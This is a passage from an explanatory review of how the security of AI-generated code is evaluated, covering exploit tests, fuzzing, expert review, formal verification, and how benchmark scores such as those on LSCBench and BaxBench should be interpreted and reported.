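Some of the 27% may be real flaws that went undetected because each program faced only one attack. Exploit variants broke a few of the programs that had resisted the original attack. But some alarms are surely false, since the queries also flagged 13% of the officially patched versions. If the queries raise false alarms equally often on models' code, about half of the 27% are false and the rest could be real flaws. The queries may also be less accurate on models' code, in which case more of the alarms would be false.

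The queries seem to miss more in models' code. They missed 40% of the exploited programs that models wrote, but only 17% of the original vulnerable versions. This may be because some of the original code, such as the GIF reader in libjpeg-turbo, had no check at all, while a model may write a check that is slightly wrong. Yu and colleagues give the example of a bounds check that is off by one.

Such errors can change which method looks best. CASE-Bench compares 13 methods of choosing which parts of a project to show a model. The rankings of these methods by security under the two verdicts had a Kendall's tau of 0.56, where 1 means that two rankings order every pair the same way and −1 means that one reverses the other. If there were no ties, the two rankings disagreed on about 17 of the 78 pairs.

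CodeGuarder, which adds general security knowledge to the prompt, did better under static analysis than a method that finds the project's own checks on the path from untrusted input to the sensitive operation. Testing with exploits reversed that order. Yu and colleagues conclude that using static analysis alone would have favoured methods whose code merely contains defensive patterns.

### What fuzzing adds to a fixed attack

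Fuzzing doesn't require a known flaw, as replaying a proof of concept does, so it can also find problems that nobody has described.

In *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, Khan (2026) tested 75 backends that GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for five tasks, including payments and file uploads. A scanner sent generated requests to each backend and reported 161 problems. In 70 of these, the server answered with an internal error instead of rejecting a bad request. One payment service accepted any number as an amount and failed when the number was too large for its database, which a fixed attack on some other weakness would not have revealed.

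Khan rates such errors as severe because an attacker could repeat the request to disrupt the service. That seems too strict as a general rule, since a server often answers the next request normally after an internal error.

The scanner judged each response by its status code and by whether it matched the description of the interface, so some of its findings are doubtful. In 24 cases, it reported a flaw because the server had refused a valid request, much as the stricter programs in Farinha's experiments did. Refusing valid requests may annoy users, but it seldom helps an attacker.

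The same oracle also missed serious flaws. In two of GPT-5.2's backends, users could make themselves administrators by adding a role to their registration request. The interface description allowed this field, so the request was valid and the response looked correct. To detect this flaw, a scanner would need a rule specifying who is allowed to choose a user's role.

Fuzzers also have trouble reaching some parts of a program. The scanner obtained a valid login for only 13 of the 75 backends, so its results reveal little about functions that require one. For C programs, a sanitizer gives a fuzzer a much better oracle, but only for memory errors and similar faults, so it would not detect one user reading another user's file.

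### Expert review and penetration testing

In a *penetration test*, a person studies a program and tries to break into it. Khan did this for 30 of the 75 backends and found 45 flaws in 22 of them, including 21 of high severity. Several of the vulnerable backends had no findings in either the static or the dynamic scans.

One program read an entire request into memory before checking the user's key, so a stranger could exhaust the server's memory with a single very large request. A payment service checked that an order was unpaid and then charged the customer, but did not lock the order in between, so several payment requests sent at the same moment could charge the customer more than once. To notice this, a tester has to understand what the service is for and think of sending the requests together.

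Khan selected the three best and three worst backends for each task by overall vulnerability score, to see both ends of the range. So the share of vulnerable backends, 73%, is not an estimate for all 75.

Review by people takes a lot of time. If an expert spent 15 minutes on each of the 28,984 programs in the CASE-Bench comparison, the work would take more than 7,000 hours, or about four years full-time. Building the benchmark's 145 tasks took ten security experts. Rebuilding one old environment took several hours, and 38 tasks needed a second round of review.

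Experts also disagree, and more so when a question calls for judgment. Yu and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When people tried to exploit programs by hand, their results matched the automatic verdicts with a kappa of 0.90. Two experts reached 0.82 when marking the code that enforces or undermines a project's security rules, and 0.77 when judging whether a model could have worked out the required security property.

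The students agreed less when they compared patches from Kumushi and Codex, as did von Arx and colleagues' raters when they judged how much a test would miss. So one reviewer's approval is better evidence that a particular attack fails than that a program is secure in general.

### Checking the defence itself

An exploit test shows that an attack failed but not why. Patir and colleagues examined the reason separately for programs written for CWEval and BaxBench. For each of 176 exploits, language models listed the secure coding practices that would stop it and grouped them into alternative defences, such as

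(A and B) or C.

A program *complies* if it implements every practice in at least one group, so here it needs either both A and B, or C. Two language models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each working program complied, and GPT-5 nano also settled their disagreements. Combining the compliance judgment with the exploit verdict gives four categories.

| | Exploit fails | Exploit succeeds |
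|---|---|---|
| Complies | Principled success | Compliant but vulnerable: 287 results |
| Does not comply | Secure by other means: 1,100 results | Actuation failure |

Principled success was the most common result. In one "secure by other means" case, a program stopped path traversal by checking that the final path stayed inside the intended folder, a sound defence that wasn't on the list of defences. Web frameworks also blocked some attacks by default. But "secure by other means" would also include attacks blocked by coincidence, so that result is a reason to look at the code more closely.

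"Compliant but vulnerable" is the more worrying category, because a reviewer with a checklist might approve the code. One program had to stop attackers from inserting extra lines into a server's response. It checked only that the user's text had valid character encoding. Line breaks pass that check, so the attack worked.

Some of the 287 results probably come from errors in the method. In samples checked by hand, the judges' final verdicts were right about 82% of the time, and 12% of the lists were missing a necessary practice. A program could satisfy an incomplete list and still be vulnerable, even if the judges had read its code correctly.

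Farinha proposes measuring *conformance*, the share of applicable security requirements that a program meets, which does not depend on any particular exploit. *Delivery* is the share of those requirements that the model received before it wrote the code. Suppose 40 requirements apply, the prompt contains 30 of them, and the program meets 27 of those 30 but none of the others. Delivery is then 75% and conformance is 67.5%. Ten of the 13 unmet requirements were missing from the prompt, so a better prompt might help more than a better model.

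In a planned study, the requirements will come from published standards instead of Farinha's own manual. Existing tools will check the requirements that pattern matching can verify, and experts will judge the rest without knowing how each program was produced. A program with a serious gap can still have a high average score. If it meets 39 of 40 requirements, it scores 97.5%, even if the one it fails is that users may read only their own files.

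### Formal proof

To prove that a program lacks a defined flaw, the developer writes a *precondition* P, which describes the allowed inputs, and a *postcondition* Q, which describes what must be true afterwards. A verifier then checks the statement

{P} C {Q},

which means that whenever an input satisfies P and the program C finishes, the result satisfies Q. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. Both leave much of the reasoning to an automatic solver. Lean is a language for general mathematical proofs that can also be used to verify programs.

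The archive library plexus-utils shows how a proof depends on its specification. The specification might require every extracted file to land inside the extraction folder. If it defined "inside" as having a path that starts with the same characters as the folder's path, the faulty check from 2016 would satisfy it. The proof would be valid even though an attacker could still write to a neighbouring folder whose path starts with those characters.

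The proof also depends on its model of the machine. On many systems, a folder can contain a link to another location. If the model treats paths as plain text and leaves out links, a file whose path looks safe could still end up outside the extraction folder.

By 2025, models could write many verified programs when given a specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports success rates of 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. Verus is harder partly because its proofs must handle machine-level details such as integer overflow. The paper suggests that models did worst in Lean because their Lean training consisted mainly of mathematics. These figures come from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so they probably understate what current models can do.

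Small models can also learn to write verified code. In *ATLAS* (2025), a specially trained model with 7 billion parameters solved 65.8% of a set of Dafny tasks within five attempts. GPT-4, the best model when the benchmark appeared, had solved 53.4%. Without training on checking specifications, the small model solved 58.4%.

The task is much harder when the model also has to write the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses Claude Opus 4.7 to write the specification, program and proof. They ran it ten times on each of 687 programming problems and translated the verified programs into Rust.

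| Stage | Programs left | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 6,870 | 100% |
| Every component verified | 1,545 | 22.5% |
| Also passed hidden functional tests | 1,316 | 19.2% |
| Specification also passed its own checks | 535 | 7.8% |

About 15% of the fully verified programs failed the hidden tests. The cause could be a weak specification or an error in the translation or the tests. Of the programs that passed, 59% had a specification that failed at least one further check. One of these checks turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on right and wrong answers. If it accepts a wrong answer, the specification is too weak. The best published result for a single model on these problems was 5.5%, by GPT-5.5, though that figure comes from a different procedure.

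Weak specifications often leave out something that people take for granted. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The model's specification required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so the function could have returned any list of that length. In an example from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), two numbers had to have no common factor other than 1, but GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that they not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

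A program can pass verification even when its specification is empty. *Spec-Harness* (2026) reports that OpenJML, a verifier for Java, accepts a postcondition that is always true. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system that writes Python programs by way of Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For those programs, it had proved properties such as termination, but not that the answers were right. Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of the acceptance rate as a measure of success, not the system, because the system's example prompt had no postcondition either.

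Wang and colleagues studied 13,716 Verus files that language models had written for 762 tasks. Of the files the verifier accepted, only 42.3% passed all the checks for empty specifications, wrong answers on test cases and differences from a reference specification. The test cases alone exposed problems in 23.6% of the accepted files.

Tests are useful even when a program has a proof, because they can expose a mistake in the specification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that some programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 verified against postconditions that were too weak and then failed the tests. But tests of a specification also cover only some cases. In *VerusEval*, only 63.2% of the specifications that passed the tests were proved equivalent to the reference.

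The remaining 36.8% are not all wrong, since the verifier may have failed to find a proof that exists. The reference specification may also be defective. Wang and colleagues examined 61 suspicious reference specifications and judged 36 of them probably defective. When they corrected one, 10 of the 11 model-written specifications that had failed the comparison were equivalent to the corrected version.

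Most of these tasks are short algorithms, so the success rates do not show how often an AI model could prove that a whole web application is secure. Hu and colleagues point out two obstacles to formally analyzing larger programs: an accurate formal model of a real program is hard to build, and the number of states to examine can become unmanageable.

### Combining the evidence

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that supports a claim with evidence. It divides the claim into parts, gives the evidence for each part and records what remains uncertain. For the archive library, the main claim might be that no archive from an outsider can make the program write a file outside the extraction folder.

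| Part of the argument | Possible evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every file name from an archive goes through the path check | Static analysis of all routes to the file system | The tool may miss a route |
| The check accepts only paths that meet the specification | Formal proof | The model of paths may leave out links |
| The specification describes the intended folder correctly | Expert review, plus test cases such as a neighbouring folder | Reviewers may overlook a case |
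| The compiled program behaves as the source code should | Exploit tests and fuzzing | Other inputs may behave differently |
| The deployed system matches the tested one | A comparison of versions and settings | Somebody may change a setting later |

The main claim needs all five parts. A proof that the check is correct does not help if one route to the file system bypasses it, and more fuzzing would not repair a wrong specification. Wu and colleagues make a similar point in their audit of patch-correctness studies, where they propose recording five things about the evidence for a patch:

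- where the tests came from and whether they guided the patch
- which behaviour they cover
- how the oracle decides what is correct
- whether the tests ran properly
- how people settled doubtful cases

They do not add these up into a score, because strength on one point does not make up for weakness on another.

Two methods that support the same claim help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose 5 vulnerable and 50 secure programs from the earlier batch of 100 pass the stronger exploit tests. A developer then scans these 55 programs with an analyser and rejects any it flags. If the analyser misses 40% of vulnerable programs and flags 13% of secure ones, as in the CASE-Bench comparisons, about 2 vulnerable and 44 secure programs remain. The vulnerable share falls from 9% to about 4%.

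That calculation assumes that the analyser finds the flaws the exploits missed as reliably as it finds the others. If it detects only flaws that the exploits had already caught, the scan removes only secure programs. All 5 vulnerable programs then remain among about 49, and the vulnerable share rises slightly to 10%.

Shared mistakes are especially likely when one model writes both the program and the tests or specification used to check it. Wu and colleagues warn that a new test may repeat the misunderstanding that produced a faulty patch. A specification can repeat a misunderstanding in the same way. For example, a model could mistakenly write a program that lets any logged-in user amend a patient's record, along with a specification that permits this and tests that expect it. The verifier would then accept a proof that the program meets the specification.

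## What a benchmark's security score says about a model

A developer can check a program in several ways before using it, but someone choosing a model has no program to check yet. They usually rely on a benchmark score, the share of tasks on which the model got a joint pass. Test errors that would mislead a developer about one program can raise or lower this score.

### When the joint pass rate is an upper bound

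Let J be the true share of programs that both work and are secure under the benchmark's threat model. Suppose the tests wrongly fail a fraction f of these good programs and wrongly pass a fraction m of all the others. The measured joint pass rate is then

M = J(1 − f) + (1 − J)m.

If f is zero, M cannot be lower than J. Von Arx and colleagues use this reasoning to call exploit-based scores a sound upper bound, since they assume that exploits raise no false alarms. But a joint pass also requires passing the functional tests, so f includes secure programs that fail those tests for a poor reason.

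In a made-up benchmark of 1,000 programs, 250 work and are secure, so the true rate is 25%. The tests wrongly pass 4% of the other 750.

| Good programs wrongly failed | Good programs that pass | Other programs that pass | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 245 | 30 | 27.5% |
| 12% | 220 | 30 | 25.0% |
| 20% | 200 | 30 | 23.0% |

In the last row, the measured rate is lower than the true rate. The score is an upper bound on the true rate only when there are at least as many wrong passes as wrong failures.

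BaxBench has both kinds of error. When von Arx and colleagues compared its functional tests with their generated ones, the two suites agreed on 80.9% of programs. In four scenarios where agreement was especially low, the researchers found two faulty BaxBench tests and two ambiguous specifications. But BaxBench's attacks miss many flaws that the generated attacks find, so its scores are probably too high overall.

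The bound is less reliable for unusually strict code. When Farinha replaced unrealistic test values in the FastAPI tasks, joint passes rose for programs written with security requirements but not for those written with the ordinary prompt. A model that adds defences without being asked may therefore perform better than its score indicates.

### Results on LSCBench

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues published results for six coding agents on LSCBench's 450 tasks. Each agent tried each task once, at its highest reasoning setting and without internet access. The task descriptions did not mention security.

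| Model | Passed functional tests | Joint passes | Joint passes as a share of working programs | Scenarios secured at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

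Kimi-K3 wrote the most working programs but got the fewest joint passes. For one task, a configuration file importer, it wrote 33 checks and fixed a bug in how the importer handled corrupt archives. None of its checks used a malicious archive, and all four of the benchmark's attacks succeeded.

Small choices often decided the result. Another task asked for a service that runs the operating system's mount command with stored values. All six programs worked, but two were vulnerable to command injection because they combined the command and the values into a single line for the system's shell to run. The other four passed the values to the command as separate arguments, which blocked the attack.

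Each of the 150 scenarios appears at three sizes, so the results also show how consistently a model avoids the same flaw. Claude Fable 5 avoided it at all three sizes in 18 scenarios, at one or two sizes in 39, and at none in 93. A joint pass on one version of a task was therefore weak evidence that the model would pass the others.

Pass rates also vary widely by type of weakness, which the average does not show. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks got a joint pass, compared with 18.3% for access control, 2.4% for server-side request forgery and 0.7% for information exposure. Wu and colleagues suggest that careful programmers routinely add a bounds check, whereas nothing in the code shows which data a server should withhold. In one task, a server reads a file at an address supplied by the user. The official fix only allows files in one folder, but the task description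 did not mention this restriction, and none of the models added it.

### The effect of asking for security

Wu and colleagues then repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. Joint passes rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3 and from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro they rose only from 18.0% to 19.1%. The share of working programs changed by at most about three percentage points.

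For three of the four models, one sentence made a bigger difference than the choice of model did in the main experiment, where the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart. A score obtained without that sentence measures what a model does without being asked, and can greatly understate what it does when asked.

Most tasks still ended without a joint pass. A model can know a secure-coding rule and not apply it, or not know that a particular project needs it. Wu and colleagues take the failures as a sign that the models lack knowledge of secure coding, but that is doubtful as a general explanation. Patir and colleagues asked four older systems 6,382 questions about secure-coding rules, and the lowest average score on any set of rules was 86.2%.

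Yu and colleagues report a smaller gain on CASE-Bench, where a general security instruction raised the average joint pass rate of six models from 12.6% to 13.9%. Those models saw a single file and wrote their answer directly, whereas the agents on LSCBench could explore and run the project. The models and tasks also differed, so it is unclear why the gain was smaller.

### Tasks chosen because something went wrong

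Every LSCBench task comes from a place where programmers once made a security mistake. For the tasks based on public CVEs, Wu and colleagues also favoured difficult cases, with fixes that touched many files and lines in large projects. This makes the test demanding, but the tasks are not a sample of ordinary programming work.

Claude Fable 5's program worked but failed the security tests on 297 of the 450 tasks, or 66%. If, for example, one in ten tasks at a company contained a comparable trap, and the model introduced no flaws elsewhere, about 6.6% of its programs would be exploitable. The share at a real company could be higher or lower, and estimating it from LSCBench requires knowing how often such traps occur.

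### Choosing the denominator

The joint pass rate is a product:

joint rate = share that works × share of working programs that resist the attacks.

On LSCBench, 21.3% of GLM-5.3's programs both worked and passed the security tests, compared with 18.0% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Among working programs, 24.5% passed the security tests for both models, so DeepSeek's lower score comes from having more programs that did not work.

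The secure share of working programs can also rise while the share of all programs that are both working and secure falls. Patir and colleagues had GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticise and rewrite its own answers to CWEval's 119 tasks. The secure share of working programs rose from 71.3% to 95.8%, but the share of all programs that worked fell from 84.9% to 59.7%. The share that were both working and secure fell from 60.5% to 57.1%, a change too small to be statistically significant. In one case, the model switched to stronger encryption that the rest of the task could not decrypt.

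A ranking can reverse depending on whether the security score is a share of all tasks or only of working programs. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a leaderboard from a software-security company, ranks combinations of a model and the agent software that runs it. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 passed both the functional and the security tests on 24.0% of tasks in Cursor and 22.4% in Codex. But 84.9% of its programs worked in Cursor and only 62.6% in Codex. Among working programs, about 28% passed the security tests in Cursor and 36% in Codex.

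That lead may be deceptive, because the tasks that Codex completed could be the easier ones to secure. A fairer comparison uses only tasks that every model completed. LSCBench has 271 such tasks, and restricting the comparison to them changes the results little. The joint rate on these tasks is 27.7% for Claude Fable 5, 25.1% for GLM-5.3, 24.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 17.3% for Kimi-K3.

A third possible denominator is the number of programs whose security tests all finished. Farinha's experiment with a coding agent on BaxBench's 28 Flask tasks shows how much this choice can change the score.

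| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt listing the tested weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Joint passes among all tasks | 18 of 28 (64%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Joint passes among working programs | 18 of 24 (75%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Not exploited, among programs whose security tests all finished | 17 of 23 (74%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |

The longer prompt looks harmful in the first row and helpful in the other two. With so few tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

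The joint rate among all tasks is the most relevant figure for someone who will use the programs as generated, because a program that does not work is no use to them. The rate among working programs is more useful to a developer who will run functional tests and discard the failures. If a report gives the joint rate and the functional pass rate, readers can divide the first by the second to get the rate among working programs.

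### How precise a score is

Claude Fable 5 got joint passes on 113 of LSCBench's 450 tasks, and GPT-5.6-Sol got them on 111. Both models passed 62 of the same tasks, so 51 were passed only by Fable 5 and 49 only by GPT-5.6-Sol. The difference between 51 and 49 is not evidence that either model is better.

If the 450 tasks were independent, the standard error of Fable 5's score would be

√(0.251 × 0.749 / 450) ≈ 2.0 percentage points,

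which gives a 95% interval of about 21% to 29%. But tasks from the same scenario involve the same flaw, and a model that avoids it once is more likely to avoid it again. Treating the 150 scenarios as the independent units, and using the published number secured at each size, gives a standard error of about 2.9 points and an interval of 19% to 31%. In effect, the 450 tasks provide about as much information as 220 independent ones.

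BaxBench has a similar structure, with 28 scenarios each set in 14 frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. A model that misunderstands one scenario may therefore make the same mistake 14 times. For a score of 60%, the 95% interval would be about ±5 points if all 392 results were independent and ±18 points if the results within each scenario were identical. The real uncertainty is between these two.

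Yu and colleagues allow for this kind of clustering on CASE-Bench. Six of its 51 projects supply 67 of the 145 tasks, and code from one project tends to reflect the same coding habits and safeguards. So they draw whole projects at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the score, and do this many times to see how much it varies. With the best of the 13 methods for choosing which project code to show, the six models together had a joint pass rate of 18.1%, with a 95% interval of 14.4% to 22.1%. Treating all 2,610 programs behind that score as independent would have given a narrower interval, about 16.6% to 19.6%.

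Running each task more times would not narrow the wider interval much, because most of the uncertainty comes from which projects the benchmark happens to include. Yu and colleagues estimate that their study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.6 points between methods, so it could easily have missed smaller differences.

These intervals do not allow for attacks that nobody tried. As an illustration, suppose that variants of the original attacks would break 7.3% of all the programs behind the 18.1% score, the share they broke in the experiment on exploit variants. The score would fall to

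18.1% × (1 − 0.073) ≈ 16.8%.

That experiment covered only 40 of the 145 tasks. If more varied attacks broke 20% of the programs, the score would be about 14.5%. Adding projects to the benchmark would narrow the statistical interval but would not reduce the error from attacks the tests leave out.

### Several attempts at one task

Some papers, including *MACGen* (2026), report the joint version of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This figure rises with k even though the individual programs are no better.

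How fast it rises depends on how a model's successes are spread. Imagine two models that each get joint passes on 25% of single attempts. One always succeeds on the same quarter of the tasks and always fails on the rest. With five attempts, its score is still 25%. The other has a 25% chance on every task, independently each time, and its five-attempt score is

1 − 0.75^5 ≈ 76%.

If all five attempts had to succeed, the first model would again score 25% and the second about 0.1%. The second model is more useful to a developer who can recognise which attempt is secure. A developer who cannot do that, but knows which tasks the first model handles well, is better off with the first.

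LSCBench shows a similar spread between models. Of its 450 tasks, 198 (44.0%) were secured by at least one of the six models, but only 19 (4.2%) were secured by all six. Wu and colleagues point out that the 44% comes from picking a successful model for each task after seeing the test results. A developer who had those tests could do the same, but would then need new tests to judge the chosen program.

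### Why scores from different benchmarks don't compare

Patir and colleagues ran the same models on two benchmarks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini passed both the functional and security tests on 60.5% of CWEval's tasks and 34.2% of BaxBench's, while the pass rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 41.2% to 3.8%. Much of the Qwen model's drop came from applications that did not work.

A model's score also depends on which weaknesses the benchmark tests. On LSCBench, 30.0% of attempts at C tasks got a joint pass, compared with 10.4% for PHP. Wu and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the kinds of flaws tested, since nearly all the C scenarios concern memory safety, the type that models handle best. A benchmark with a larger share of C tasks would give the same models higher scores.

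Even two scores labelled "BaxBench" may have come from different tests. Leaderboard files that Farinha read in October 2026 list a joint rate of 56.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with the ordinary prompt. Von Arx and colleagues report 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they corrected two functional tests and left out attacks that exhaust a server's resources. The higher score therefore does not mean that Sonnet 4.5 writes more secure code than Opus 4.5. Both models date from 2025, so neither score describes the best current models.

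Endor Labs has published newer results from tasks involving code that developers once changed to fix a vulnerability. The prompt tells the agent to follow security best practices, an instruction that LSCBench's main experiment omits. Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* ranks the successor to Claude Fable 5 first. Its score can be compared with others on the same list, but not with Fable 5's 25.1% on LSCBench.

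The agent software also affects these scores. Haynes (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.7 sets new records in the Agent Security League*, reports joint rates for that model of 22.9% in Cursor and 20.1% in Claude Code. Each combination of model and agent ran once per task, so part of the gap may be due to chance. Published scores can also change. Haynes listed 17.3% for GPT-5.4 in Codex, while a later version of the leaderboard lists 21.8%.

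Comparing models is more reliable within one benchmark because they all face the same tasks and tests. But a ranking can depend on how researchers judge security. On CASE-Bench, using static analysis instead of exploits changed the ranking of methods for choosing which project code to show a model.

### Wording the result

Claude Fable 5's results on LSCBench support some common kinds of claim but not others.

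| Claim | Does the score support it? |
|---|---|
| At least 66% of its programs for these tasks worked but were exploitable under these tests | Yes, if the attacks that succeeded were genuine |
| At most 25% of its programs for these tasks worked and were secure | Yes, if the tests seldom failed good programs, and apart from sampling error |
| It did better than Kimi-K3 on tasks of this kind | Probably, since chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 8.7 points |
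| It writes more secure code than GPT-5.6-Sol | No, the difference was two tasks |
| Three quarters of the code it writes is vulnerable | No, the tasks were chosen for past flaws, and some programs failed for other reasons |
| It writes insecure code even when asked for security | No, the repeat with a security reminder did not include it |

Even a score of 100% would not show that a model writes secure code in general, because the score covers only the tasks, weaknesses and attackers in the benchmark.

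To let readers judge what a score means, a report needs to state:

- where the tasks came from, and how the researchers chose them
- which weakness classes the attacks cover, how many attacks each program faced, and what the attacker could reach
- the exact prompt, including any mention of security, and what other project code the model saw
- the model version, the agent software and its settings, and the date of the run
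- the number of attempts per task, and whether one success was enough
- how often the tests gave the wrong verdict on programs known to be secure or vulnerable
- the uncertainty, and whether it treats tasks, scenarios or projects as independent
- the number of programs with each outcome, including runs without a result

The last item is easy to provide and settles most disputes about which denominator to use. For Claude Fable 5, Wu and colleagues list 113 programs that passed both sets of tests, 297 that passed only the functional tests, one that passed only the security tests, 39 that passed neither and none that lacked a result. Readers can calculate whichever rate they need from those five numbers.
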